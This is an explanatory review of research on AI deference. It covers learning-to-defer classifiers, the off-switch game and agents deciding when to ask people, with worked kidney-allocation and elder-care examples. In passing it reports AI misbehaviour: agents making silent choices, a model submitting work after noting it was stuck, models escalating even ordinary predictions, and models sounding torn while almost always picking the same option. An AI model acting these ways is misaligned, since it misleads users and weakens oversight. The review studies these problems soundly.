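Their training method adds one extra output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. On each training case, the classifier scores better for putting probability on the correct label, and also for putting it on "defer" if the person got that case right. Suppose the best possible model gives one label a 70% chance and the other 30%, and the person is right on 80% of such cases. The ideal outputs are in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which scale to 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the person.

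Training both parts together lets a model of limited capacity concentrate on the cases the person handles badly. Madras and colleagues tested their version on data about criminal defendants and patients, using simulated decision-makers. They made one decision-maker unreliable by randomly flipping 30% of its answers about one group of people, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to defer less often on that group, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone.

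These methods need both the correct answer and the person's answer for every training case. If a hospital used its ethics committee's verdicts as the correct answers for value choices, the committee would be right by definition, and the system would learn to defer every case unless it was penalized for deferring.

Newer work no longer assumes that a person is equally reliable all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and adjusts how much it defers. It outperformed standard methods, though only in tests with simulated experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead uses workload to predict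 accuracy, which it models as rising at first as people learn the task and falling later as they tire.

A system can also choose what information the person sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra information is worth buying for someone only if it reduces that person's expected loss by more than its fee. This can change who should decide. Suppose the surgeon's expected loss is 3 and the committee's is 2.5, so the committee is the better choice without extra information. If a full patient history has a fee of 0.5 and would cut the surgeon's loss to 1 but the committee's only to 2.4, the best choice is the surgeon with the history, for a total of 1.5 including the fee.

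People are often worth asking because they know things the system doesn't, but *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that such hidden knowledge generally prevents the system from learning to defer in exactly the right cases. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time about patients she has met and 55% of the time about others, while the AI is right 70% of the time about both. If she has met half the patients but the AI can't tell which, its best policy is to defer every case, which gives 75% accuracy. If it knew whom she had met, it could defer only those cases, and accuracy could reach 82.5%.

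### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of deference in which a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or block it. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

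People do make mistakes, though. Let the action be worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, so that acting is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

Value of deferring = 0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 10 × e = 5(1 − 2e)

The table also shows an action that the robot thinks is 80% likely to be good.

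| Person's error rate | Value of deferring, action 50% likely to be good | Value of deferring, action 80% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | 4 | 7 |
| 30% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 3 |
| Robot acts without asking | 0 | 6 |

If asking carries a 1-point penalty, deferring at the tie is worthwhile only if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. When the robot is 80% confident, deferring is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than 20% of the time, even with no penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

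A constant error rate is a simplification, because in the paper's model the person errs more often when less is at stake. If the person's choices are fairly noisy (a noise setting of 10), they err 27% of the time when an action is worth plus or minus 10, and 47.5% of the time when it is worth plus or minus 1. Deferring is then worth 2.3 points in the first case and only 0.025 in the second, so small stakes rarely justify an interruption.

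Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, consider a person who can't tell two options apart when the gap between them is small. If the AI knows the gap is that small, deferring is worse than taking the better option itself, partly because their model penalizes the person's indecision. If the AI is unsure about the gap, deferring can still be best.

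In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, an AI that stored only a best estimate of the person's preferences, with no measure of its uncertainty, never deferred. But exaggerating the uncertainty isn't a good fix, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted was less useful to the person.

### When the person is torn too

Deferring improves accuracy only if the person can see something that the AI can't. A near tie for the AI is often a near tie for the person as well, because the same facts make the choice hard for both. Consistent with this, people change their answers when researchers repeat hard kidney questions. As the person's error rate approaches 50%, the value of deferring falls to zero, however much is at stake. The off-switch model is too optimistic because it treats people as reliable whenever the stakes are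 high. A surgeon can be just as unsure as the assistant whether waiting time or benefit matters more, even with 10 points at stake.

Other kinds of tie give different results. If Brandt's cross-match is missing, the assistant needs that result from the laboratory more than someone else's decision. If the patients are exactly equal, there is no mistake for a person to correct.

If the patients are incomparable, neither choice is the right answer, so the person has no error rate to put into the formula. Benavoli and colleagues also study a version of the game with several competing values, but their results cover only situations in which one of the AI's moves beats another on those values. Otherwise, the AI remains undecided about whether to defer.

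If the surgeon favours Alvarez and the kidney specialist favours Brandt, an assistant that chooses whom to ask effectively chooses the patient. The hospital should decide in advance who receives such cases.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Sometimes the choice belongs to the person it affects. Suppose the hospital offers Alvarez an older kidney now, and he could instead wait for a better one. He and the assistant both find the choice close, but it is his to make because he will live with the result. He might commit himself to one option, in Chang's sense, and so gain a reason that the assistant could not have supplied. If he tosses a coin or tells the assistant to pick, he has still decided how to settle the matter. An assistant that accepted the kidney without asking would take that decision away from him, whether or not he would have chosen well.

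Ownership is much less helpful in choosing between Alvarez and Brandt, because both have a claim to the kidney and neither claim belongs to the coordinator.

Another reason to defer is that someone must answer for the decision. An undecided surgeon can still answer for her choice by stating the criteria she used, recording the choice and responding to a complaint. But if she approves whichever name the assistant puts first, the record will show a human decision when the order of the list determined the outcome. A published tie-breaking rule avoids this problem, because people can answer for the method without deciding each case.

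The person may also have preferences that the AI doesn't know about. People usually know their own wishes best, so asking is partly a way to choose more accurately. Indecision weakens this reason more than the others, but the AI can't tell whether the person is undecided until it asks. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she has a definite preference, and satisfying it is worth 10 points. A guess between two options would satisfy it half the time, so asking gains 0.4 × 5 = 2 points over guessing. If she replies that she doesn't mind, the AI can pick, and asking again would gain nothing. If she is torn over something important in her own life, the AI should still leave the choice to her, because it is hers to make.

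### What people do with the cases they receive

The deferral rule uses the person's expected loss. Designers often estimate this from how well people do alone, which assumes that they do equally well when an AI defers to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw some predictions and, in place of the rest, a message that the model "defers to you".

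The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the true diagnoses. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones (about 11% of those withheld). A real system would have to rely on something like its own confidence and would probably select less well. The table gives the clinicians' results on the conditions where the AI's prediction was selected for withholding.

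| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness or loss of interest could account for some of that rise. After the three cases without AI, clinicians in the group with withheld predictions had to confirm that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some may still have taken a deferral as a "no", or given more thought to the conditions the model gave predictions for.

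Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had. Experience with the tools may help, but the clinicians who had it were also more likely to be physicians and tended to be older. The study was also too small to test the difference properly.

The experiment used questions with correct answers, so it is weak evidence about how people decide near ties. It does suggest that hospitals should measure how well people do on cases that an AI has actually handed over. It also suggests a risk in partial deferral. If the assistant assessed Alvarez's claim but deferred on Brandt's, the surgeon might count the missing assessment against Brandt.

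Which cases people receive can also affect their judgment. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that learned deferral sends people a disproportionate share of the rare cases. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3% of the training scans. Three methods each deferred roughly a tenth of all scans, but between 38% and 48% of the rare ones.

Pesenti and colleagues tested how such a skew affects people by having 226 participants sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were. They also recognised a smaller share of the non-smooth galaxies when those dominated. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two, though the overall difference between the groups was not significant in the main statistical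 test.

One possible explanation is that a long run of identical answers makes people doubt themselves. In the skewed groups, participants who changed their answer after a longer run were more often wrong, though this analysis was exploratory. Nobody had told them what mix to expect, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. The participants were not experts, and the algorithm's skewed selection was enough to cause their errors, which had nothing to do with prejudice.

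A decision-maker's prejudice can also do harm. Madras and colleagues tested a remedy in which the AI defers less often on groups that the decision-maker treats unfairly. This requires measuring the unfairness, which is hard when neither patient is the correct choice.

A person's bias, like a language model's, has the most influence when the choice is close. By the same logistic formula, with noise of 1, a bias of 0.5 towards one kind of patient raises that patient's chance from 50% to 62% when the two claims are equal. In 100 exact ties, a surgeon with this bias would give about 62 of the kidneys to the patients she favoured, while a lottery would give them about 50. When patients are exactly tied, the assistant should therefore run the lottery instead of asking the surgeon to choose.

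## How AI agents decide whether to ask and how a request should be built

When an assistant names a patient, someone else has to act on its advice. Many AI systems now work as agents, which use tools to send emails, edit files, buy things and book appointments. A hospital's agent might reserve an operating theatre, call a patient in and register the kidney in that patient's name.

If an adviser picks badly in a close call, someone still has a chance to notice, but an agent may act before anyone sees that there was a choice, and some actions can't be undone. The agent also continues its other work while a person is silent, so later steps may build on a guess. One person may oversee several agents, so each question delays the answers to the others.

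Agents make many choices without asking anyone. *Atlas* (2026), a paper on how researchers follow long agent runs, quotes one who complained of "forks in the road" where the agent silently picked one of five routes on a matter of taste. These silent choices are not neutral. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), shopping agents given no instructions about values leaned towards cheaper products.

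### Permission and missing facts

An agent can ask the user for permission ("May I delete this file for good?") or for a fact ("Which of these two files?"). *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats these as separate responses. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model can act, ask permission, request a fact or refuse. In 48 matched pairs of scenarios, only one feature differs: whether the user asked for the action (scope), how serious a mistake would be (stakes), whether the action can be undone (reversibility) or whether other people will see the result (visibility). In one pair, the proposed action is either moving an image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deleting it permanently.

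Ten models judged every scenario five times. Scope had the largest effect, with models choosing to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't asked for the action. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. Visibility had almost no effect. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough because 13 of the 24 scenario pairs used to measure them also differed in some other way.

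Agreement with people was a poor test of whether a model responded to such changes. A simple keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, matched the majority of three student annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

The wording of the question mattered too. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to each model in five equivalent formats. Changing the format shifted how often the model chose to act by up to 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Models whose answers varied more when the question was repeated also shifted more between formats, which fits the idea that wording matters most when a choice is close for the model.

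Every model also asked less when it had to carry out the task with simulated tools than when it judged proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The cause is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways. For instance, when acting, the model had to devise the action itself, and the prompt never mentioned permission. A hospital that tested its agent only by showing it proposed actions could still badly overestimate how often the agent would ask. Written rules helped a great deal. When a policy settled whether to ask, the three models tested on it scored at least 97%.

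### Weighing errors against a person's time

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies Chow's rule to an agent that can escalate to a person whose answer is always right. The penalty for not answering is the cost of that person's labour. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%.

Researchers tested eight models on four kinds of prediction: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. They told each model how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. From these choices, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for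 GPT-5-nano. Neither threshold is wrong in itself, since the models weren't told how serious an error would be, but a buyer could not have guessed either one from the model's size or maker.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated without the hint, and found overconfidence in 66% of the comparisons. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy was 80% overall, close to its true 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of comments.

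The table shows how often two models made the right decision about escalating when an error cost four times as much as asking.

| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B got almost every decision right, even on film choices, which the training had left out. But the training corrected the model's arithmetic without teaching it how accurate it was. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and was right only 48% to 68% of the time at the same cost ratio. An agent will rarely have such a hint in a real close call.

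### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted 1,131 gaps in 300 programming and database tasks. The gaps were missing details, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about one of these gaps. The table shows how often two models, both since superseded, solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

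| Model and task | With all the information | When it had to find the gaps and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% |

An agent that fills three out of four gaps still fails the task. The agents missed many, and GPT-5.4 found only about a quarter of the gaps. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

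Trinh and colleagues discourage constant questions by scoring agents on both the share of gaps they find and the share of their questions that hit a gap. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions gets a combined score of 14.5%. The researchers also trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one, and a bonus for covering more gaps. Its questions and success rate both improved, even on the kind of task it hadn't trained on. Without the bonus, those rewards make a question worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap, no matter how trivial the gap is or how busy the person is.

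Asking everything at the start doesn't work, because many gaps appear only once the work is under way. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% from the task description alone. However, an answer can come too late to help much. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of the instructions and supplied it at set points during the work. In one group of tasks, agents that knew the goal from the start succeeded 80% of the time, and those that never learned it succeeded 40% of the time. The success rate was 78% when agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only 44% when they learned it halfway through. Information about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed useful for longer.

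Agents told the goal after the midpoint of a task did about as well as agents never told it, and learning of a missing constraint that late still helped on programming tasks. Gulati and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. It seems best to settle the purpose of a task before starting and to ask about details as they come up. When the agents decided for themselves whether to ask, they did neither well. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

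### Sharing one person's attention

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one requirement for its task. In each period, it can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the requirement, or wait, and it can also submit a question.

For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, both measured in failed searches. The first sets when to ask. The second sets when to stop searching while the question is pending, since the agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer. It should keep searching as long as

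chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of one period's delay / chance the person is available) > cost of a search

In one example, the penalty is 1 for an answer from the person, 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for each search. The person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. A first search has a 30% chance of success, which would avoid both the answer and the wait, so it is worth 0.3 × (1 + 2) = 0.9. After five failures the chance is about 2%, so another search is worth only about 0.07, less than its penalty, and the agent should stop searching. The agent should ask at once and search while it waits if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, but should ask only after three failed searches if it is 8.

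An agent that has other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because the reply can arrive while it works. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time. The best order for answering requests depends on the whole queue, and adding a third task can reverse which of the first two the person should deal with first. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend central coordination. Across 864 simulated sets of tasks, their method cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules for asking. They calculated these gains assuming that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess.

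A backlog of questions should also make agents more willing to act alone. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay to later questions in the penalty for asking. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10. If the penalty for asking is 1 when the queue is empty, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%. If a long queue raises that penalty to 4, the threshold falls to 60%. Exactly at the threshold, asking and acting have the same expected penalty, so the agent can do either.

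### Tests of balanced values

These studies mostly test cases where an agent lacks facts, permission or confidence in a prediction. Trinh and colleagues required every gap to have a single clear resolution, which excludes cases where values are closely balanced. In Wang and colleagues' model, the missing requirement already exists and the agent needs only to find it or be told, whereas a close call between values has no such answer in the records.

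*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which nine models faced three situations with two defensible courses of action each. In the first, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In the second, an agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent could answer a bank customer's privacy question directly instead of sending a link. Each situation had five levels of severity and five wordings with the same morally relevant facts, and each model faced every combination 100 times.

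Changing only the wording shifted how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models the shift exceeded 50 points in at least one situation. In the bank case, six models averaged close to 50% across all five wordings, which Libert and colleagues compare to tossing a coin. A model could also average close to 50% by always answering directly under some wordings and never under others.

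The test measures consistency, so a model that always waits for a person scores as well as one that always acts. The test therefore doesn't show when an agent should ask. Waiting also affects the outcome of the leak, because the chemicals keep escaping.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. The models escalated 68% to 100% of the time, with or without the hint. The researchers see this as a sensible response to moral uncertainty, but at least three of the six models were cautious enough to escalate most ordinary predictions too. The results also don't separate close dilemmas from lopsided ones, so the models may have been reacting to the subject rather than to how close the choice was.

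| Study | What the agent lacks | Tests balanced values? |
|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Permission, sometimes a fact | No |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, predictions | Certainty about a prediction | No |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, car dilemmas | A person's moral verdict | Partly |
| Trinh and colleagues | Facts or clear instructions | No |
| Wang and colleagues | A requirement for the task | No |
| Libert and colleagues | A decisive reason for either option | Yes, but for consistency |

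Other evidence is indirect. *D2VBench* (2026), which tests models on everyday value dilemmas, examined 100 replies that fitted none of the listed options. In 62, the model referred the matter to formal channels such as the police or the courts, which may be deferral or a way to avoid the question. None of these tests compares how often agents ask when a choice between values is close with how often they ask when it is lopsided. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) calls it an open question whether a model in such a dilemma should refuse, ask or take a position.

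### When agents ask too much

People stop reading requests when agents ask often, which limits asking as a remedy for silent guessing. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these figures to argue for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

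Suppose letting the command through loses 100 points. An early request then saves 17 points on average, and one made after 50 others saves 5. If the earlier requests cause the whole decline, each reduces what a later request saves by about a quarter of a point through lost attention, in addition to the time it takes. Asking about a low-stakes tie may gain less than that.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31, a poorly worded request showed a command but not its effect. An agent shouldn't treat a run of approvals as evidence of what the user wants, because the approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

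People can read requests more critically, though. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This may be because plans contain more to object to, but plans also give the reader something to decide.

Replacing questions with rules written in advance can let more overreach through. In an early sample of 94 people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up. Models follow clear rules well, so the problem is probably how people write them. A hospital should test a rule on past cases before relying on it.

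### What a good request contains

An agent should first decide where it can get the answer. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates missing facts, such as an order number, from choices between acceptable options, such as two colours. The records may contain the missing fact, but only the user can say which colour she prefers.

A request should state the decision, the effect of each option, what can be undone and when the agent needs an answer. Users in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) wanted to see alternatives together and to know what the agent had failed to find. In a close call, the agent should also name the criterion on which the options differ, because the person may want to change the criterion rather than pick an option.

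*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system whose requests contain a question, labelled choices, a recommendation and the supporting facts. A recommendation is useful when one option is better, but in a near tie it could easily determine the person's choice, so the agent should leave it out unless the person asks for it. The agent should also give the same kinds of facts about each option, put the options in random order and accept "either" as an answer.

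A plain "yes" often doesn't settle which option an agent should take. Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a fixed approval. After simple requests for permission, the agents went ahead 97.5% of the time. When the question had offered an alternative, they still took the originally proposed action 65% of the time. The request should therefore ask for the name of an option, and the agent should check any unclear reply.

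The agent also has to explain in its request what it will do if nobody replies. It can pause, contact someone else or follow a rule the organisation has already set. Silence shouldn't count as consent to an irreversible action. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as when a donated kidney deteriorates in storage, so the organisation should choose the fallback in advance.

Sometimes the agent should make a provisional choice and carry on. This beats waiting when

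chance that the person changes it × cost of undoing it < cost of waiting

Suppose an agent must choose between two layouts for a report, and the person is equally likely to want either. If changing the layout later takes two hours, guessing adds an average of one hour of work. If waiting for an answer would take three hours, the agent should pick a layout and say that it did. Changing the layout takes longer as more work depends on it, so the agent should first do the work that suits both layouts. It should also pick only a layout that would be acceptable as the final one, in case nobody reviews the choice.

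An agent can put questions for the same person in one message if they can wait equally long, but each needs its own answer. An urgent or irreversible decision should have its own message so that it doesn't get lost among minor ones. The agent should ask about the purpose of a task without waiting to collect other questions.

### A request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a donor kidney goes into cold storage at midnight, and the hospital must name a recipient by 6:00. The hospital's AI agent may request test results, book operating theatres and message staff. Only the surgeon on duty, Dr Osei, may decide between patients whose claims are close. If no surgeon replies, the kidney goes to whoever has waited longer, under the hospital's rule.

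At 1:00 the agent finds that Brandt's cross-match is missing. It asks the laboratory, because the surgeon can't supply it. Meanwhile it books a 7:00 theatre slot that either patient could use.

At 2:00 the laboratory reports that Brandt can take the kidney. The choice is now close, and no further test would settle it. A provisional choice would be a mistake, because the agent would have to tell one patient about the transplant and perhaps take it back, while waiting two hours delays nothing. The agent also has two questions for Dr Osei about next week's clinic, which it holds until morning. It sends her this message:

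> Please choose who receives the kidney now in storage. I need your answer by 4:00. Brandt has waited 2 years and would gain about 15 years of life. Alvarez has waited 6 years and would gain about 10. I listed them in random order. Both patients can take this kidney, and no test results are outstanding. The choice depends on whether waiting time or expected benefit should count for more. Once surgery begins, it can't be undone. Please reply "Alvarez", "Brandt", "either" or "call me". If I have no answer by 4:00, I will phone the second surgeon. If neither of you has answered by 5:00, the kidney goes to Alvarez under the longest-wait rule.

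At 2:40 Dr Osei replies "Yes, go ahead". The agent asks which patient she means instead of assuming she chose the first name on the list. She answers "Brandt, for the extra years".

Before acting, the agent checks that neither record has changed since it sent the message. If a new result had ruled Brandt out, her answer would no longer apply and the agent would have to tell her so. Nothing has changed, so it registers the kidney for Brandt and records her reason. At 8:00 it sends her the two questions about the clinic in one message.

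## What to tell a user about a close call

The AI's message to Dr Osei asked her to make a decision. More often, someone asks an AI for advice about a choice that is already theirs, and the AI has to decide how much to tell them about how close the options are.

In another invented case, Nadia's father can no longer live alone. He could move in with Nadia, 200 miles away, or go into a care home in his own town. Both would be safe and cost about the same. With Nadia, he would see her every day instead of once a month. In the care home, he would stay near the friends he has played cards with for thirty years. He says he would be happy with either. Nadia asks an assistant which to choose.

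### What a useful disclosure contains

Telling a user only that a choice is close won't help much if they already knew that when they asked. A useful disclosure also explains why the options are close, what would make one better, and whether any recommendation is based on a reason or is an arbitrary pick.

As in the kidney case, the most useful thing to tell the user is why the options are close. The table gives a sentence the assistant could use for each kind of near tie, based on slightly different versions of Nadia's case.

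| Kind of near tie | What the assistant could tell Nadia | What would tip the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "These two care homes match on everything you listed." | Any small advantage, such as a shorter drive |
| Incomparability | "He would have either your company or his friends', and I can't rank one above the other." | A large change, or her own decision about which matters more |
| Missing fact | "I don't know whether the care home can manage his diabetes." | A phone call to the care home |
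| Moral uncertainty | "It depends on whether children have a duty to look after their parents themselves." | A good argument, or advice she trusts |
| Split opinion | "Your two brothers are both certain, and they disagree." | A way of deciding that the family accepts |

If an assistant tells Nadia "it's a difficult choice" without mentioning an unanswered question about diabetes care, she may spend a week examining her conscience when she should have phoned the care home.

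The part about what would tip the choice is also the easiest to check. If the assistant tells Nadia that it would favour her house if her father's friends stopped visiting, a tester can add that detail and ask again. If the assistant still doesn't recommend her house, the explanation was wrong. A tester can't check a statement like "this is difficult" in this way. A developer can also check whether the choice is close by asking the question with the options in both orders before the assistant replies. This is safer than relying on the model's own description, because Hosseini and colleagues found that models often misjudge whether two options are comparable.

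If the assistant picked one of the options, it should tell the transplant coordinator how it chose, for example by using a random number. It should not make up a reason afterwards, which is a real risk because a language model can write a plausible argument for whichever option it has just named. The coordinator should copy the disclosure into the hospital's records along with the name, because it has to stay with the answer.

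### A poor reply and a good one

A poor reply to Nadia might read:

> This is a very hard decision, with good arguments on both sides. On balance, I think your father should move in with you, because family support matters a great deal at this stage of life and you would have more time together.

A good one might read:

> I don't think either option is clearly better. Safety and cost are about equal, so the choice is between seeing you every day and staying near his friends. I can't rank those two, and a small change, like a slightly cheaper care home, wouldn't settle it. But if his friends could rarely visit the care home, I would suggest your house, and if you would have to give up your job to look after him, I would suggest the care home. Do you already feel that seeing you every day or staying near his friends matters more? If not, and you want me to pick, I will use a random number and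 tell you the result.

The poor reply sounds modest, but "on balance" implies that the assistant weighed the options, which it may not have done. Nadia already knew that family support counted in favour of her house. The reply doesn't explain why that support outweighs thirty years of friendship, and the same sentences could have recommended the care home with "old friends" in place of "family support". She would probably believe that the assistant had found something decisive.

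The good reply takes longer to read, and it contains claims that could prove false. It also includes the one question that Nadia can answer and the assistant can't. A reply that long would be absurd for a trivial choice such as which of two films to watch, where "You'd probably enjoy either, so toss a coin" is enough.

The assistant should tell Nadia "I can't rank those two" only if that's true. If it would recommend Nadia's house in 95 runs out of 100, whichever option was listed first, it has a preference, and saying it can't rank them would mislead her.

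### Firm choices and hesitant words

Some evidence suggests that models describe choices as harder than their answers imply. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90b and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, running each model 15 times. Every run included three kinds of trade-off. A "taboo" trade-off is between a deeply held value and an ordinary one, such as workers' safety and profit. A "routine" trade-off is between two ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. A "tragic" trade-off is between two deeply held values, as when the head of a company can afford safer factories or less pollution, but not both.

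The models rated how difficult each decision was and marked their choice on a scale between the two options.

| Trade-off | Average difficulty | Chose first option | Chose midpoint | Chose second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

The models rated tragic trade-offs about as difficult as routine ones, yet chose the same side in 52 of 60 runs. People in earlier studies found tragic trade-offs the hardest of the three types, and their choices split roughly evenly. Hubbard and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to crocodile tears, because a model appears to agonise and then almost always favours the same values. They worry that users will trust a model more because it seems to struggle.

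The study measures how often the models made the same choice, not how sure they were, so they may have been repeating a slight preference. The average answers fit this reading. On a scale where low numbers favoured the first option and the midpoint appears to be 4, the average was 1.48 for taboo trade-offs and 2.65 for tragic ones. The models leaned less strongly on the tragic trade-offs, which they reported as more difficult.

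The comparison with people is also loose, because a group can split evenly when each member is certain. The models chose the first option more often in all three kinds of trade-off, even in the routine ones, where the split was 26 to 3, so a bias towards whichever option comes first may explain some of the result.

Even so, a user who asks once could be misled, because they see a recommendation described as difficult and can't tell that the model would recommend the same thing in nearly every run. A more honest reply would be "I find this hard, but I usually put immediate threats to people's safety first".

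Other models often express no hesitation. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, gave 100 everyday dilemmas to GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. When told only to think step by step, each model committed to an action without mentioning anything unknown or uncertain in 50% to 72% of its outputs. In 15% to 31% of outputs, it named at most one person with a stake in the outcome.

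Cooper and Velásquez then wrote a prompt that required five sections. The model had to describe the main person, list everyone with a stake, project the consequences at least two steps ahead, state what remained uncertain, and only then decide. The share of outputs that stated no uncertainty fell to between 1% and 24%. When the researchers removed the uncertainty section from Sonnet's prompt, Sonnet mentioned far fewer doubts.

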